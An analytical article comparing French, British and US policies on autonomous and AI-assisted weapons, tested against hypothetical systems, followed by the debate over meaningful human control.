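The 2021 opinion excluded software that only helps staff make decisions, on the grounds that it isn't lethal in itself. The committee covered that software in January 2025, in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies by the French Armed Forces*. The 2025 opinion contains nine principles and twelve recommendations on subjects ranging from medicine to data security. Those that matter most for weapons deal with testing, delegation and responsibility.

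Developers must clearly define each AI system's uses, verify and approve it for those uses, and check it again as the system or its uses change. Testing recognition software on launchers in open desert, for example, would not clear it for use in a wood. The committee also wants a full legal review whenever the forces adopt AI, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire.

In the committee's view, how much a person must decide depends on the context, including how hostile the surroundings are, and on the commander's assessment. It says AI systems should let commanders raise or lower the level of automation where appropriate. For instance, a gun might only recommend targets near a busy airport but fire by itself during a mass drone attack. The committee says it "must be possible to automate certain tasks" in such attacks.

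Commanders have the least time to check whether the software is working properly during a mass attack, when automation is most useful. The committee relies partly on training to address this. *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025) says soldiers must learn to recognise when a system is degraded and when they need to "reprendre la main" (take back control).

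Commanders must also keep the right to reject what the software recommends. The opinion says that doubt based on intuition is legitimate, and that a commander who has such a doubt should check the result "whenever possible". Human decisions must go in a report to the higher authority, and the ministry must define the responsibilities of everyone involved, down to the people who label the training images.

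The 2025 text is more permissive than its language about human judgment suggests. Its list of possible uses includes "targeting support, or even targeting" and "combat decision support, or even combat decision-making". The examples under those headings are modest, such as better estimates of collateral damage, but the headings leave room for software that does more than advise.

### Advice, not law

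Neither opinion is legally binding. The armed forces minister chooses all 18 members of the committee, whose task is to inform political and military leaders. The 2025 opinion leaves decisions on deployment to "the responsible authorities". A commander who sent out a SALIA without a time limit would be ignoring a recommendation, but would break a rule only if orders, doctrine or the law also required a limit.

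Binding rules come from the law of armed conflict and the French penal code, which punishes war crimes. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to military systems.

The ministry first responded cautiously in 2021, promising to study the opinion and saying that the minister would comment later, according to the trade publication ActuIA. It also condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons, which it defined in almost the same words as the committee. Later that year, France (2021) went further in a working paper for UN talks, basing its proposals on the committee's recommendations. It wrote that people would always set the rules and the mission framework and "make critical decisions over the use of force".

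The distinction is therefore French government policy as well as ethical advice, but the government could change it without a vote in parliament, much as the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09.

### AMIAD, the defence AI agency

In March 2024 Parly's successor, Sébastien Lecornu, presented a strategy to speed up military AI. Two months later the ministry created AMIAD, the *Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense* (Ministerial Agency for Defence Artificial Intelligence). The ministry wanted what it calls sovereign control, meaning that France should not depend on foreign suppliers for military AI.

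AMIAD develops software, helps put it into weapons programmes and works with companies and researchers. It had 202 staff in March 2026, including 29 researchers, and expects to have more than 300 by 2027, according to Le Gleut and colleagues. Its supercomputer, Asgard, was delivered in September 2025 and is unrelated to the British Army project of the same name. Engineers can use the supercomputer to train and test models on secret data that France does not share with its allies.

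A unit called SANGRIA assesses the risks of algorithms meant for defence systems. It examines the whole system around an algorithm, including how people supervise it and take back control.

Data is a more basic problem. AMIAD told the senators that it still gathers much of its data by hand and staff sometimes have to travel to a unit to collect it. Drones used in training record flights and images every day, but units often erase the recordings, even though they could help France's software tell a launcher from a timber lorry.

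Many of AMIAD's early products are not weapons. The table separates some of its tools from the projects closer to combat.

| System | What the software does | Type and status |
|---|---|---|
| IA FPN | Alerts flying instructors early when a trainee pilot is struggling | Training; shown in 2024 |
| Resistance | Translates speech on a phone without a network | Support; shown in 2024 |
| Oreille d'or ("golden ear") | Picks out relevant sounds from large acoustic recordings | Surveillance; shown in 2024 |
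| DeMAIA | Marks people and equipment up to three kilometres away on a Griffon armoured vehicle's cameras | Surveillance in combat; shown in 2024 |
| Arcadia | Links sensors, commanders and weapons | Decision support; in development |
| Proteus | Follows several drones at once and helps operators aim a gun | Weapon; AI version awaiting delivery in July 2026 |
| Pendragon | Coordinates about 20 robots on the ground and in the air | Experimental combat unit; planned for 2027 |

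DeMAIA draws a red rectangle around a person at the edge of a forest, and the crew decides what to do. If engineers connected the same output to an automatic gun, this surveillance tool would also do targeting and become part of a weapon.

### Mistral, Airbus and a French Maven

The French AI company Mistral AI is working with Airbus, Thales and Safran.AI on Arcadia, a military AI project meant to give France a home-grown system comparable to Palantir's Maven. Arcadia is part of the targeting cycle, but work with Mistral can also include office tools such as chatbots and document processing, which AMIAD calls the most widespread military use of AI.

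The ministry describes the wider aim as a "kill web", in which any sensor could send data to any commander or weapon that needs it, instead of information passing from one stage to the next as in a traditional kill chain. A drone that spotted a launcher could alert an artillery battery and an aircraft at the same time, and software could help commanders choose between them. As long as people make that choice, Arcadia is decision support, and the 2025 opinion applies to it but the SALA and SALIA rules don't.

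A French system would reduce dependence on an American company, but would not remove the risk of bad data. Le Gleut and colleagues mention reports that linked Maven to targeting errors behind the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. They don't take a position on who was responsible, but use the case to warn that out-of-date or incomplete databases can have grave consequences when this kind of software relies on them, wherever it was made.

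### Pendragon: a combat unit of robots

Pendragon is the French project that will test the idea of a SALIA most directly. The Army's future combat command and AMIAD run it jointly and aim to have a first robotic combat unit by 2027. The unit would combine about 20 flying and ground robots that cooperate autonomously, including in aerial swarms, and navigate without satellite signals.

The ministry set a general aim instead of the detailed specification it would write for a normal weapon, and it now tries out technology from companies and laboratories as it becomes available. AMIAD assembles the system, and the ministry keeps control of the overall design so that it can replace parts later. This approach should suit a field where, according to the senators, an enemy finds a counter to new technology in about six weeks.

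AMIAD told the senators that it wants software to direct the robots through "raisonnement tactique autonome" (autonomous tactical reasoning), which the software would update in real time. The software should eventually propose tactics that are new to French doctrine. These might surprise an enemy, but they could also make supervision harder, since officers would have little experience to judge them by.

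The 2021 conditions would apply here if the robots carry lethal weapons. The software could reassign robots within the mission its commander had set, but it would need approval to send one after a new kind of target or into a new area. In a unit whose plan changes every few seconds, the commander would have to write a framework that lets the software adapt while still limiting what it can do.

Le Gleut and colleagues describe the work as under way but report no trial results, and they don't specify who would authorise the robots to fire. Pendragon has funding for its present experiments, but its future after 2027 is uncertain. The senators want it to become a full weapons programme. Under the updated defence spending plan, only "first" robotic capabilities are expected by 2030.

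### AI in guns, missiles and the Rafale's companions

The weapons nearest to service use AI for narrower jobs. The Army built Proteus, a vehicle-mounted 20-millimetre gun for shooting down drones, from existing equipment. The first version is already in use. The second adds AI that improves detection and tracking, but operators still control the gun. Some French attack drones could also use software to steer through the last part of their approach, but the software would not select the target.

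The most autonomous systems planned for the Rafale, France's main combat aircraft, are drones that would fly with it. They would need to do much of their work without the pilot's help, because an enemy would try to cut their links to the pilot. During work on the updated spending plan, the Senate added a goal of developing these collaborative combat drones. The senators want France to begin work on them "without delay", and note that the US and China are ahead. The drones are still some way off, and a separate stealth combat drone is behind schedule for lack of money.

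### What the Senate says France lacks

Overall, the senators judge that France is not ready for a war of robots. It has a few thousand drones, while Ukraine uses nearly 15,000 a day. At the end of 2024 its forces had 31 counter-drone systems and 150 jamming rifles, and the updated plan would raise the number of counter-drone systems to only 43 by 2030.

Money is part of the explanation. The original spending law for 2024 to 2030 gave drones €5 billion out of €400 billion, and about 90 per cent of the drone money was for a handful of large programmes rather than large numbers of cheap drones. The update raised the drone budget to €8.4 billion. Le Gleut and colleagues complain that the ministry has spent only 28 per cent of the drone funding. Even that overstates the spending, because it includes €745 million budgeted for 2026. Payments in 2024 and 2025 came to about €675 million.

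The senators consider poor organisation a bigger danger than poor technology. Separate teams, each with its own plans and funding, work on AI, drones, counter-drone defence and command systems. The report recommends joining them up through a programme of at least €1 billion modelled on the British Army's Asgard.

On autonomy, the senators don't want France to rule out any area of research. They want it to develop "increasingly autonomous systems" for defence without adding many new rules. They keep the principle of "contrôle humain approprié" (appropriate human control), but don't want it to impose limits that would leave France behind less scrupulous rivals. They also argue that the idea of a lethal weapon loses its meaning when drones fight drones.

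That argument works for an interceptor that hits an unmanned drone over empty ground, but not for one that hits the wrong aircraft. In 2021 the ethics committee asked who would be responsible if an automatic defence destroyed an aircraft that was not hostile. It listed the possible answers, from the soldier who switched the system on to the officer who chose to use it there, and said that an investigation might struggle to choose between them.

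## How would the same weapon fare under the three countries' rules?

The three sets of rules are easiest to compare when they deal with the same equipment. Suppose that each country wants to put these hypothetical systems into service:

- A ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches.
- A search drone flies for 30 minutes over an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. After an enemy jams its radio link, it finds and attacks armoured vehicles by itself.
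- Target-list software proposes targets to pilots, who approve or reject each one.

None of the three countries forbids any of these systems outright. The table gives the most likely answers. The US answers are based on the January 2023 directive, and the French ones mainly on the ethics committee's advisory opinions.

| System and country | Classification | Who must approve | What a person must do | What the text leaves open |
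|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun, US | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Ordinary acquisition officials, with no senior review | Watch, and be able to stop the gun | How many seconds the sailor needs |
| Ship's gun, UK | Probably automated, not autonomous | Depends on the risk rating, if the software counts as AI | Supervise the gun or set its limits | Whether fixed-rule software counts as AI |
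| Ship's gun, France | Automated weapon or SALIA | The commander, for its use; the opinions name no approver for development | Set the limits of the mission | Which of the two categories applies |
| Search drone, US | Autonomous weapon | Three senior officials, twice | Set the time, area and targets before launch | Whether someone must be able to recall it |
| Search drone, UK | Autonomous system, but not "fully autonomous" if officials find the human involvement appropriate | The second permanent secretary if the risk is severe or critical, otherwise a lower body | Set the limits and justify them | Whether limits alone give enough control |
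| Search drone, France | SALIA, if it cannot exceed its limits | The commander, for each mission; no named approver for development | Set the target, area, time and rules of engagement | Whether a person must choose each vehicle |
| Target list, US | Outside the directive, or part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No senior review in either case | Select each target | Where a "weapon system" ends |
| Target list, UK | Digital system that uses AI | Depends on the risk rating | Approve each target | Whether a list counts as "AI in kinetic effects" |
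| Target list, France | Decision support | The "responsible authorities" | Accept or refuse the risk, and overrule the software if necessary | How much checking is enough |

### The ship's gun

The gun is the easiest weapon to get approved in all three countries, but for different reasons. The US exempts it from senior review because it protects a crewed ship from sudden attack, targets equipment and has a sailor supervising it. Under the Department of Defense's definition of supervision, the sailor must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the gun has malfunctioned, so a stop button that failed along with the gun's computer would be a problem.

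The definition doesn't specify how quickly the sailor must be able to act. Nobody can assess each missile in the time the gun needs to shoot it down, so in practice the sailor's job is to stop the gun if it starts firing at the wrong target.

The exemption depends on how the Navy uses the gun. If the Navy mounted it beside an ammunition depot with nobody inside, the gun would need both rounds of senior approval, because it would no longer be defending an installation "with personnel".

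In Britain, staff would first have to decide whether the gun contains AI. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes autonomous systems, which choose between courses of action, from automated ones, which "only perform pre-programmed actions". A gun that applies fixed tests of speed and direction seems automated. But the ministry's chart of AI techniques includes some rule-based methods, such as expert systems, and staff must decide unclear cases. If engineers later added learned image recognition to the gun, the rulebook would clearly apply.

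France doesn't need to settle the gun's category, because under the Comité d’éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie des systèmes d’armes létaux*, the refusal of fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA) does not extend to simple automatic functions or to lethal weapons that integrate some autonomy (SALIA), provided human command keeps its role.

### The search drone

Suppose the drone's operator picks every target while the radio link works, and the drone picks targets itself only when jamming cuts the link. Under US rules, the second mode alone makes the whole weapon autonomous, because "armoured vehicles" is a class of target, not a specific group. Like the drone in the wood, this drone fits none of the exemptions from senior review.

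Under the directive, a fully autonomous offensive weapon has a difficult route to approval. This description is more accurate than Just Security's reading that the directive currently authorises no such weapon.

The directive lists jamming, false signals and lost communications among the causes of failure that designers must prepare for, so the reviewers couldn't dismiss jamming as bad luck. Losing the radio link doesn't alone require the drone to stop, since it may still be able to track its position and stay within its intended area. But if the enemy also blocks satellite navigation and the drone can't determine whether it is still inside the square, it has to break off because it can no longer consult an operator.

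British officials would have to examine the jammed mode separately, because the rulebook requires teams to assess the effects on people for every mode of operation and level of autonomy. The drone has every kind of limit the ministry suggests, on place, time and function, and its sponsors could argue that these amount to meaningful human control. A sceptical reviewer could reply that a commander who can neither see the 100 square kilometres nor recall the drone has very little control over what happens there. The text supports both arguments, so the outcome would depend heavily on who had to approve the project.

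In France, whether the drone counts as a SALA depends on which definition applies. It would not be one under the Ministry of the Armed Forces' 2021 wording, reported by ActuIA, because it can't change its own rules. It would be one under the wider parliamentary definition of 2020, which is reproduced in the ministry's reading list, *Biblioveille SALA*. Pribetich, who reserves the final decision to engage for people, would let the jammed drone search but not fire.

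Jamming also makes it less certain that the drone would count as a SALIA. According to a French press account republished by SD Québec (2021), SALIA differ from SALA in letting people take back control as a last resort. If that must be possible throughout the flight, the drone no longer qualifies once it loses its link. However, the committee's detailed conditions require emergency deactivation only where appropriate, so its opinion probably doesn't require that people always be able to take back control.

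### What if the drone's mission changes?

Under their rules, the three countries assess a change differently. The US considers whether the mission still matches what senior officials approved, Britain considers whether the human involvement still suits the context, and France mainly considers whether the commander or the drone made the change.

In the first case, a busy road crosses the search area. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cross the whole square in 15 minutes, so the commander's information about the traffic could be useless halfway through the flight. The law of armed conflict might forbid all three countries from carrying out the attack, however they classify the drone.

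This change affects the outcome most under the British rules. When the context of use changes, the team must re-examine how people control the weapon, and limits that were adequate in an empty desert may be inadequate here. A higher risk rating could also send the decision to a more senior official.

In the US, the drone would still be autonomous and need both approvals. An approval for use in the desert might not cover the road, because a substantially different environment requires a new review. The officials would also have to verify that the drone's design and planned use account for the risk to non-targets. In France, the drone would remain a SALIA, but its commander would have to reassess the situation and might need to limit the drone to a much smaller area.

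If the road were empty but the flight lasted six hours instead of 30 minutes, no policy would rule the weapon out on duration alone, because none sets a maximum. A US approval would still hold unless the longer mission differed substantially from the one officials had reviewed. British reviewers could decide that a six-hour limit no longer gives the commander meaningful control. A French commander could write six hours into the mission's limits, but a drone that could extend its own flight beyond those limits would count as a SALA, which France rules out, rather than a SALIA.

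The search drone already needs senior review in the US, so changing its target from armoured vehicles to soldiers wouldn't change the route to approval, although an existing approval for vehicles wouldn't cover people. The change would matter more for the ship's gun, which would lose its exemption if the Navy meant it to select people as targets.

British staff would have to assess the effects on the people under attack, which could raise the risk rating, but the rulebook doesn't ban human targets. The French definition of a SALIA doesn't exclude them either. The lack of a ban is a weakness in all three policies, because software that can recognise a tank may be unable to tell whether a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

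### The target list

Whether the US directive covers the target-list software depends on where the software runs. If it is built into an aircraft's weapon controls, it is arguably part of a semi-autonomous weapon, a category that includes "cuing potential targets to operators". The directive's rules on human judgment, testing and legal review would then apply. If the same program runs on a server at headquarters and sends its list to the pilots, it may not be part of a weapon system, in which case the directive wouldn't apply. The directive doesn't settle where the boundary lies, because "weapon system" is defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary.

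Congress could make that boundary matter less. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording would cover AI on the server at headquarters as well as on the aircraft.

The British rulebook avoids the problem by explicitly including object recognition and decision support software. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that mistakes in such systems may be subtler than a robot's, because their output usually isn't physical. Staff must label the target list as AI-generated. They should also identify other sources of information, so that they understand how much the software influences the pilots.

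France also covers the software without calling it a weapon. The ethics committee writes in *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* that AI is not in itself a weapon. But its recommendations on legal review and on the right to overrule software would both apply to the target list.

The committee also wants decision-support tools to offer reliable "solutions réflexes" (reflex solutions) when the person deciding is mentally overloaded. This could help a pilot under fire, but an overloaded pilot is the least able to notice that the software is wrong. The opinion does not specify what a pilot should do when there is no time to check.

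### Should the software count as a weapon?

Trump's order to update the directive prompted two proposals for dealing with this kind of software. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, want to change what counts as an autonomous weapon. They argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs the weapon.

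Bondar and Mande's definition would cover any "agent", whether in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In Ukraine, a strike by one small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, and they see software as the only way to use such drones in much larger numbers. They want the US to build that software quickly, so their proposal is not mainly a call for restraint.

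The proposed definition would close a loophole. If an air force stopped asking its pilots for approval and let the target-list software send each target straight to a missile, the software would select the targets and the missile would hit them. A supplier could argue that neither product was an autonomous weapon because neither did both, even though together they did everything the directive is meant to control. A sensible official would probably treat them as one system, but the definition would make that much clearer.

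It would not cover the target list as long as pilots approve every attack. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That far broader test would include the target list, but could also include software that decides which artillery battery gets ammunition first. Two reviews by three senior officials would be a poor fit for programs that suppliers update every month, and officials might approve them with little scrutiny.

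Noah Tan argued in Just Security in July 2026 for keeping the existing framework and tightening its terms. In one of Tan's examples, a brigade spots a formation of tanks and, 20 minutes later, sends a drone swarm after that formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

The directive could make the answer depend on whether the drones can tell the original tanks from any others. If they can, they are still attacking targets that a person selected. If they can't, they are searching an area for a type of vehicle, like the search drone, and should need the same approval.

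Tan also wants the Pentagon to explain where "agentic warfare" belongs. The AI company Scale AI uses this term for systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions. Clearer terms would help, since even specialists use the existing ones loosely. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that does everything by itself, but later in the same paper it writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

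A better definition of a target group would still not bring the headquarters software under the directive, because the software falls outside the meaning of "weapon system". Tan accepts that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected machines rather than in a single weapon, which is close to the CSIS argument.

The Pentagon could combine the two proposals by adopting the CSIS definition without the broader test, clarifying target groups as Tan suggests, and writing separate rules on testing and records for software that only recommends targets. Britain's rulebook already regulates such software without treating it as a weapon.

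## What is meaningful human control, and why is it disputed?

The British rulebook requires "meaningful human control" without defining it, so a reviewer could cite the phrase either to approve or to stop the search drone. The campaigners who introduced the phrase in 2013 wanted a rule that would stop such a weapon. Philosophers, lawyers and officers have since given the phrase several other meanings. They disagree most about whether a person must judge each attack or may judge a whole mission before it starts.

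### A phrase aimed at British policy

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. The group set it out in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of UK policy. A government spokesman had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles.

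Article 36 thought that a bare promise of control could cover almost anything. It called for meaningful control over "individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

- Information: the operator and planners must know about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- Action: a person must take a positive step to start the attack.
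- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

This rules out weapons that people control only by setting limits in advance or by giving empty approval. The group wrote that someone would always set some limits, but that this alone was "clearly not sufficient". Article 36 (2015) told members of Parliament that control had to be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. The Ministry of Defence now uses the group's phrase but accepts limits set in advance as a possible form of control, which is much of what the group wanted to prevent.

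One attack can include several objects, such as a column of tanks. But in Article 36's view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes several attacks that each need to be considered separately. The search drone would fail this test if it hit one vehicle in an empty field and then found and hit another beside a farmhouse.

In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) put the group's question to diplomats. The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, but people often dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the shortened phrase could mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. For example, a sailor who can switch off a gun controls the weapon, but may have no say in which object it fires at.

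### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt at a full theory is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. It starts from an account of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go out, so the process behind their inaction doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that isn't their own.

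Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as a single process. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, both of which are necessary.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. For this it has to register the relevant facts, and not by luck. Let P be the fact that children are present at the target. Borrowing from the philosopher Robert Nozick, the authors require that:

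- if P were true, the system would register that children are present;
- if P were false, it would not.

Both statements cover situations that never arise as well as those that do. For example, a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal. A system can be fallible, but someone must decide how reliable it needs to be for its purpose.

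The system must also act on the facts it registers. If the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the system must call it off.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and can also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be the operator. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink.

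### The two conditions in one attack

Suppose the search drone has lost its radio link and finds an armoured vehicle marked with a red cross, carrying wounded soldiers. The commander wanted to destroy fighting vehicles and spare medical ones.

The test for tracking is whether the drone would hold its fire here but attack the same vehicle without the marking. If its software recognises only the shape of the hull, it would attack in both cases and so fail the test, even on a day when every vehicle it encountered happened to be an enemy tank. Engineers could teach the software to recognise the marking. The commander could instead send the drone only where no ambulance can go, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that changing the surroundings can also bring a system under control. They compare this to giving self-driving cars their own lanes.

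Whether the tracing condition is met depends on who knew about the weakness. It is met if the engineers told the commander, who understood the weakness and accepted responsibility for the mission. But if the engineers assumed the commander would allow for the weakness, and the commander accepted responsibility while believing the software could read markings, then nobody had both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The paper calls this a responsibility gap, which can arise even if nobody means to misuse the weapon.

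In a third version of the example, a commander knows that the drone can't recognise ambulances and sends it anyway to gain an advantage. The paper argues that this satisfies both conditions, because the drone does what its commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack is lawful. The example also shows a weakness in the theory, because the result depends on whose reasons count as "relevant", and the paper acknowledges that people can disagree about that.

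Wood objects to the tracking condition. He imagines setting his office thermostat on a day when a colleague with a medical condition is coming, and forgetting that the cold could make the colleague ill. The thermostat can't respond to that moral reason, but it is still under his control, and the failure is his. He argues that a weapon nobody can recall may likewise extend a commander's will, if the commander sets its limits and ties its use to a definite decision. This is persuasive for a commander who understands the weapon, but it doesn't help one who can't find out what the weapon will miss. Wood also assumes throughout that armed forces and manufacturers act in good faith.

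### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoided much of this argument by proposing rules for the weapons and their use. On 12 May 2021 it asked states to adopt a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others. The table applies these proposals to the ship's gun and the search drone.

| ICRC proposal | Ship's gun | Search drone |
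|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Passes, because engineers can read its fixed rules | Depends on how well its makers understand the learned recognition |
| Ban weapons designed or used to apply force against people | Passes while it fires only at missiles | Probably passes, although tanks have crews |
| Limit the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature | Passes | Passes for tanks |
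| Limit duration, area and scale | Passes if the crew switches it on only under threat | 30 minutes and 100 square kilometres may be too much |
| Limit the situation, for example to places without civilians | Usually passes at sea | Fails if a busy road crosses the area |
| Require supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | Passes if the sailor can stop it in time | Fails once jamming cuts the link |

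Paul Scharre predicted in Defense One (2021) that if states took up these ideas, they would argue about what "unpredictable" means. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives part of an answer. It compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". The ICRC thinks weapons that keep learning after activation would probably be unlawful by nature, as would complex swarms whose behaviour emerges from many interacting machines. France's Pendragon robots could face this objection if they carried lethal weapons and chose their own targets.

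The 2026 paper also sets commanders a demanding test. Before activating the weapon, they must assess every strike it might make in its area while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. They can do this for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea. For the search drone, each extra kilometre and minute adds possible strikes, until no commander could consider them all. The ICRC sets no maximum area or time, but its test is a reason to set both.

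### Why require control, and what critics reply

**Legal judgment.** The law places some duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC infers that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, even if machines do some of the technical work. The campaign group Article 36 went further in 2013, arguing that proportionality requires a moral decision rather than a calculation because nobody can specify the exact point at which civilian harm becomes excessive.

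The scholar Roorda, as summarised by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, replies that commanders can make that decision before launch. On this view, commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures properly will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Others, such as Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide close to the time of each attack.

Roorda's reply fits the wording of the law, and the ICRC agrees that a person always makes the decision to launch, so the dispute is about how much a commander can foresee. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to weigh: the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, the supervision it needs, whether anyone can switch it off, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. A general running a war may not be able to weigh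 all of that for each weapon.

**Responsibility for errors.** Stop Killer Robots told diplomats in Geneva that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). The obvious person to hold responsible for a weapon's errors is the commander who sent it. Using the weapon outside the conditions it suits would be the commander's mistake.

This works well when the commander knew the risk, but badly in the ambulance case, because criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent and the misled commander had neither. Punishing that commander anyway would be unfair, and a court might refuse to do it. There is a psychological problem too. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a "moral buffer" between people and the results of a machine's work. An army can name a responsible officer in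 advance, but the officer also has to feel responsible early enough to prevent the mistake.

The strongest argument against strict human control is that people make terrible mistakes and software might make fewer. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former officer in the US Army Rangers describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, so he gave permission to fire. The fire wounded two Rangers. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, while Zampaglione and colleagues note that even drone crews far from the fighting suffer from fatigue, distress and overload.

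Ramos draws the opposite conclusion from his own error. He thinks AI could have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he wouldn't let it make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he doubts that software can distinguish between these. But he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

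So the answer probably differs from place to place, and only evidence can settle it. An average error rate also wouldn't show how far each error spreads, since a fault in recognition software may recur in every drone that carries it, while one exhausted platoon's mistake stays with that platoon. If software is better at spotting certain errors, an army can use it to check people without replacing them.

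**Human dignity.** Some people think letting a machine decide to kill a human being is wrong, however accurate the machine is. Thomas Nash, then director of Article 36, said in International Business Times' *Rage Against The Machines* that doing so crosses a "fundamental moral line". Human Rights Watch links the objection to the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies.

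The strongest reply to the dignity argument is that killing with other weapons is no more respectful. An artillery shell kills soldiers the gunner has never seen, and its victims hardly seem to die with more dignity than those of a drone. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner at least decided to hit that place at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whoever matches a stored profile. Landmines are a closer comparison, and many states have banned those that target people, though mainly because they also kill civilians. The dignity argument seems strong against weapons that target people but weak against a gun that shoots down drones. The ICRC's proposals make roughly the same distinction.

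The ICRC also warns that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict and may interact with enemy systems in unforeseen ways. Two automatic defences might fire at each other before anyone could tell an attack from a malfunction. A critic could reply that nervous people start fights too, and that a government may feel less need to retaliate for a lost drone than for a dead pilot. That is plausible for a single incident at sea. But France's ethics committee feared that leaders may also use force more readily when none of their own people are at risk.

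### "Judgment" or "control"?

The Pentagon's directive requires appropriate human judgment rather than "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use. This wording fits the way the US uses force. A commander uses judgment in launching a fire-and-forget missile, but nobody controls it in flight. The US government also wants a flexible standard, and "control" raises the question of who can stop the weapon at any given moment. According to Wood, the language has also changed for a political reason, because some states came to see "meaningful human control" as too politicised. UN negotiators have moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which accommodates both camps.

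A person can also control the release of a weapon while exercising hardly any judgment, as when a pilot approves each target on a list with no time to check any of them.

The choice between "control" and "judgment" makes less difference in the national rules than the argument suggests. Britain uses "control" but accepts limits set in advance, and the US uses "judgment" but also requires some means of controlling the weapon. The ship's gun would be acceptable under either word, and the search drone might be. The drone would clearly fail only if a rule required a person to consider each attack, whichever word that rule used.

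Jovana Davidovic of the Oslo peace research institute PRIO argues that both terms are vague unless governments specify why, how and at what stage they want people involved. The stage is the most disputed of these. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues for focusing on human judgment embedded in the system instead of "meaningful human control". Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the opposite view, that earlier human input can't replace control by the person using the weapon. Grounded Curiosity is right that earlier input can't account for facts that change after the design is finished, but an operator can't make up for bad training data in the last few seconds before using the weapon.

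### "The enemy won't wait"

Al Carns's argument that Britain's adversaries will not care about a human in the loop is common and has some force. Waiting for human approval can mean losing a ship, and providing that approval can require people an army doesn't have. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of authorised strength, and some as little as 30 per cent. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to move drone operators off the battlefield, and the eventual goal is full autonomy.

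*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) also objects on practical grounds that it seems paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then restrict them until they meet demands for human control. It proposes "meaningful human command" instead. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, called the rule that a person must trigger the weapon outdated because it no longer holds even for conventional weapons.

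These points are stronger arguments against requiring approval for every shot than against control in general, because limits on area, time and target can be set beforehand and don't slow the attack. The ICRC's proposals would not rule out a supervised gun that fires faster than a person can. The search drone, by contrast, may circle for half an hour, which leaves time for a human decision, but it lacks the radio link to receive one.

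An enemy's lawbreaking doesn't release anyone else from the law, which the ICRC stresses applies "in all circumstances". A weapon with weak controls may also help the enemy, who can try to hack it or feed it false signals. A drone's speed is no advantage if this sends it towards friendly troops.

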